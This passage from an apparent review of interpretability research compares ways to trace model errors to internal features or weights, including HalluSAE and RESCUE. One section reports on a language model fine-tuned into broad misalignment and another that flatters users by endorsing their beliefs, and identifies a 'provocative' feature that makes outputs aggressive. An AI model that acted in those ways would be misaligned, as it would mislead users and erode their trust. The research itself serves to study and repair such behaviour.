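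They tried the method on two models, collecting 35 pairs of completions from the first and 148 from the second. The first had been fine-tuned on inaccurate health information and had become misaligned more broadly. The second sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. For each model, they took the 100 features with the largest difference in attribution. For comparison, they also took the 100 whose activations differed most between the misaligned model and a separate, aligned one.

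They tested all of these features by steering, suppressing each one in the misaligned model and strengthening it in the aligned one, then used GPT-5 to grade the new completions. In both cases, more of the features chosen by attribution changed the behaviour, and their average effect was larger. They also plotted the typical effects of random features as a baseline. The comparison supports using attribution to choose candidates, because a feature can differ greatly between two models without affecting the behaviour in question.

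The same feature ranked first by attribution for both models. Strengthening it in the aligned models increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than any other feature on either list. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature, because the words most closely associated with it include "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable", and because steering with it made completions aggressive and incendiary.

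These increases show that the feature can produce unwanted behaviour, but not how much it contributed to the original completions. A grader may mark incendiary text as misaligned even if the original model went wrong in a less obvious way. Suppressing features in the misaligned model tests more directly what caused its behaviour, and suppressing many of the features on the attribution list did reduce misalignment. To measure a feature's effect on a single completion, one would still need to suppress it on the same prompt and compare the probabilities of the two answers before and after.

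The attribution score is also a first-order estimate. Dupre la Tour and Mossing suggest integrated gradients as a possible refinement but did not use them.

### HalluSAE and false answers

Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HalluSAE*, attributed false answers by Gemma-2-9B to SAE features and used those features to detect other false answers. They first chose a range of layers by measuring the squared distance between an answer's SAE activations and the average activations for true answers. The difference between false and true answers in this distance grew about 20-fold from layer 23 to layer 35, which they call a "phase transition". Some difference is expected, because true answers tend to lie closer to their own average than false answers do.

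Within those layers, they scored each feature by its direct contribution to the wrong token over the right one:

C = s × d · (W_wrong − W_right)

Here *s* is the feature's activation, *d* is its direction, and the two *W* terms are the tokens' rows in the output matrix. For example, if a feature has an activation of 2, and its direction has a dot product of 0.5 with the wrong token's row and −0.3 with the right token's, its score is 2 × (0.5 − (−0.3)) = 1.6. The formula uses the activations computed by the SAE's encoder, so it avoids the double counting that comes from separate projections.

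The score measures only a feature's direct effect on the output. A feature at layer 23 also affects 18 later layers, which could strengthen, cancel or reverse that direct effect. The score is also biased towards features that already represent the chosen answer. For the Sydney mistake, a "Sydney" feature would probably rank above "largest city", even if "largest city" had led the model to choose Sydney.

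Chen and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the activations of the 100 features with the largest average scores. On HaluEval, which supplied the training examples, the classifier separated false from true answers with an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.84 for the best existing method they tested. On TriviaQA, which was not used in training, the AUROCs were 0.80 and 0.79.

They describe the selected features as "mechanistically responsible" for false answers, but they never ablated or steered any of them. Their evidence consists of the following results:

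- A classifier using the selected features had a higher AUROC than one using random features (0.93 versus 0.76 on HaluEval, and 0.80 versus 0.68 on TriviaQA).
- In layers 23 to 35, the total contribution score of a layer had a correlation of 0.99 with the difference in distance between false and true answers.
- Four features responded most strongly to particular kinds of false answer, such as replacing one year with another. Of the ten answers that activated each feature most, nine or ten were false.

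The first result shows that the selected features carry information about whether an answer is false, but those features could represent a consequence of the mistake or something that often accompanies one. The second compares two quantities computed from the same SAE activations, so they could rise together without either causing false answers. The third follows partly from how the researchers chose the examples, since they looked for features whose strongest activations all came from false answers.

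Some of the figures are also inconsistent. The AUROC on TriviaQA is 0.80 in the main results but 0.84 in an appendix that compares the method with random features. Random features score 0.68 in one comparison and 0.62 in the other, although the second comparison used only random features with high activations. These differences don't change the ranking, but they make the size of the method's advantage uncertain.

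HalluSAE therefore supports a claim about detection. The causal claim would need at least an ablation of the 100 features on new questions.

### Predicting an error without explaining it

A feature can predict mistakes well without causing them. For example, an image model might have a feature for fog and often make mistakes when that feature is active, because fog hides the objects. Ablating the feature wouldn't restore the missing detail.

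In *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors*, Nakaya, Higuchi and Ishida (2026) aimed only to predict errors. They studied YOLOv8n, an object detector that draws boxes around objects and labels them. For each box, a separate estimator predicted whether the detector had made a mistake and, if so, what kind. One version of the estimator used the detector's outputs and the box's size and position, while another also used the detector's internal features.

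The comparison of the two versions covered 16 conditions, which combined two datasets, two pairs of random seeds and four stages of training. Internal features improved error identification in 15 of them, but the benefit depended on the kind of error.

| Kind of error | Conditions in which internal features helped |
|---|---|
| Box around background | 16 of 16 |
| Duplicate box | 16 of 16 |
| Badly placed box | 16 of 16 |
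| Wrong label and badly placed box | 12 of 16 |
| Wrong label only | 2 of 16 |

Internal features helped the estimator least on wrong labels, the errors most like a language model answering "Sydney" instead of "Canberra". A missed object has no box, so there is no internal feature to examine. Internal features helped rank boxes by how likely they were to be wrong, but they usually made the estimated probabilities less accurate.

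The researchers then used the predictions to choose which images to label for further training. They weighted each predicted error by how much correcting that kind of error would improve the detector's score. In one comparison, they started from the same detector and changed only the rule for choosing images. A rule that favoured images with rare internal features collected more errors than theirs (8,642 versus 8,320 per 100 images on a driving dataset, and 8,638 versus 8,609 on a dataset of everyday scenes). But after retraining, the detector scored lower than it did with their rule, by 0.31 points on the driving dataset and 0.63 points on the everyday scenes.

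Another control makes the role of the internal features less clear. When Nakaya and colleagues shuffled the features between images, the score on the driving dataset was 0.10 points higher than with each image's own features. On the dataset of everyday scenes, the correct features gave the best result. They conclude that this comparison can't isolate the contribution of each part of their method.

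None of these experiments altered an internal feature in the detector, so they can't show that any feature caused an error, and Nakaya and colleagues don't claim they do. Better predictions can still help in deciding which images to label, even if the cause of the mistakes is unknown.

### RESCUE and repairs without subspaces

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, did intervene on the model, but they looked for the source of errors in its weights instead of in feature subspaces. They studied Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose feedforward layers have three weight matrices. The "gate" and "up" matrices together determine each neuron's activation, and the "down" matrix writes the result to the residual stream. RESCUE looks for a small set of rows in these matrices, which the researchers call an *error circuit*, such that setting the rows' outputs to zero corrects a group of mistakes.

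The search has three stages:

1. Another language model minimally corrects each wrong solution. With the original weights fixed, RESCUE learns which rows to switch off so that the corrected solutions become more likely. It also uses problems the model already solves, to avoid spoiling correct answers.
2. The model, with those rows switched off, writes four new solutions to each problem. Reinforcement learning adjusts the choice of rows according to whether the answers are right and how good the reasoning is.
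3. RESCUE switches groups of rows back on if doing so barely affects accuracy.

The researchers can either ablate the selected rows or retrain only those rows. Ablating about 1.5% of the rows, without retraining, raised accuracy on mixed sets of grade-school maths mistakes from 0% to 50.5% for Qwen and from 6% to 69% for Llama. The next table shows accuracy on GSM8K after retraining. LoRA is a common way to fine-tune a model through small added matrices, and "first stage only" omits the reinforcement learning and the final pruning.

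| Model | Original | LoRA | First stage only | RESCUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 80% | 88% | 87% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 73% | 50% | 73% | 77% |

Average accuracy on eight other benchmarks stayed at 66.6% for Qwen and fell from 62.4% to 61.3% for Llama.

Liu and colleagues also found separate circuits for ten recurring mistakes, five per model, such as failing to drop the lowest value before taking an average. Switching off between 0.26% and 0.74% of the matrix rows raised accuracy on the problem sets for these mistakes to between 76% and 95%. For two of the mistakes in each model, they compared the circuit with ten random circuits that had the same number of rows in each matrix and went through the same optimisation. The random circuits averaged between 0% and 13.5% accuracy, and the best reached 30%, while RESCUE's circuits reached 90% to 95%.

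These controls make it unlikely that switching off just any set of rows of that size would have worked. But the accuracies were measured on whole sets of problems, including those used to find the circuits, so they partly reflect how well the search fitted known examples. In a similar experiment on medical questions, retraining raised accuracy on the selected mistakes from 3% to 78.5% for Qwen and from 0% to 81% for Llama. But on the public benchmark the questions came from, accuracy rose by one percentage point for Qwen and didn't change for Llama.

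The researchers also ablated the same ten circuits on reworded versions of the problems, without searching again. Accuracy still improved for all ten mistakes, but the average gain fell from 87 to 15 percentage points for Qwen and from 75 to 46 for Llama. Ablating one Qwen circuit, which the researchers associate with keeping track of changing quantities, had raised accuracy from 1% to 91% on the original problems but raised it only from 17% to 25% on the reworded ones. After a new search on the reworded problems, ablation raised it to 95%. The Llama circuits seem to capture something about the reasoning, but much of the improvement from ablating the Qwen circuits appears to depend on the wording.

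RESCUE repairs errors without dividing a hidden state among features. Each row produces one number, so switching off a set of rows requires no projection, and researchers don't have to check whether feature directions overlap. The method also needs no dictionary and leaves no reconstruction error, but it requires a corrected solution for each mistake and many runs of the model.

A set of rows doesn't describe what went wrong. The names of the ten mistakes come from how the researchers sorted the problems, not from anything they found in the rows. Many neurons are polysemantic, so a list of them is hard to interpret. If researchers traced the Sydney mistake to a "largest city" feature, they could predict that the model might also name Toronto as Canada's capital or Istanbul as Turkey's. They could then test that prediction on prompts they hadn't used to find the feature. With only a set of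 rows, they couldn't make such a prediction without first running the model on new problems.

Liu and colleagues didn't test feature subspaces, so RESCUE's results don't show whether such subspaces would give better or worse repairs. Li and colleagues' error subspaces raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH-500 by about five percentage points, while RESCUE's retraining on grade-school maths changed it from 48% to 47%. The two studies used different procedures, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

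The two approaches could also be combined. When switching off a circuit corrects an answer, the original and repaired runs share the same prompt, so the difference between their hidden states can't come from wording or subject. Researchers could divide that difference among feature subspaces to describe what the repair changed. They would still have to check that the repair had reversed the original mistake instead of producing the right answer in some other way.

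### What each case establishes

| Case | Error signal | Treatment of overlap | Test by intervention | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abid and colleagues | Loss for the right class, minimised by changing concept weights | Fits all concepts together | Changes the hidden state during the search, but no separate test of the explanation | The method finds planted cues that a classifier relies on, though not necessarily the cause of each mistake |
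| Dupre la Tour and Mossing | Difference between the loss gradients of two completions, multiplied by the feature's unusual activity | Projects onto each direction separately | Steering, compared with random features | Attribution finds more features that can change unwanted behaviour than activation differences do |
| Chen and colleagues | Direct contribution to the wrong token over the right one | Uses the SAE encoder's activations | None | The selected features help to detect false answers |
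| Nakaya and colleagues | None; an estimator learns from labelled errors | Does not divide errors among directions | None on internal features | Internal features help to predict most kinds of detection error, but rarely wrong labels |
| Liu and colleagues | Loss on corrected solutions, then rewards for new ones | Selects individual rows of weights, so needs no projection | Ablation with random controls of the same size, then retraining | Switching off a small set of rows can correct many known mistakes, with weaker effects on reworded problems |
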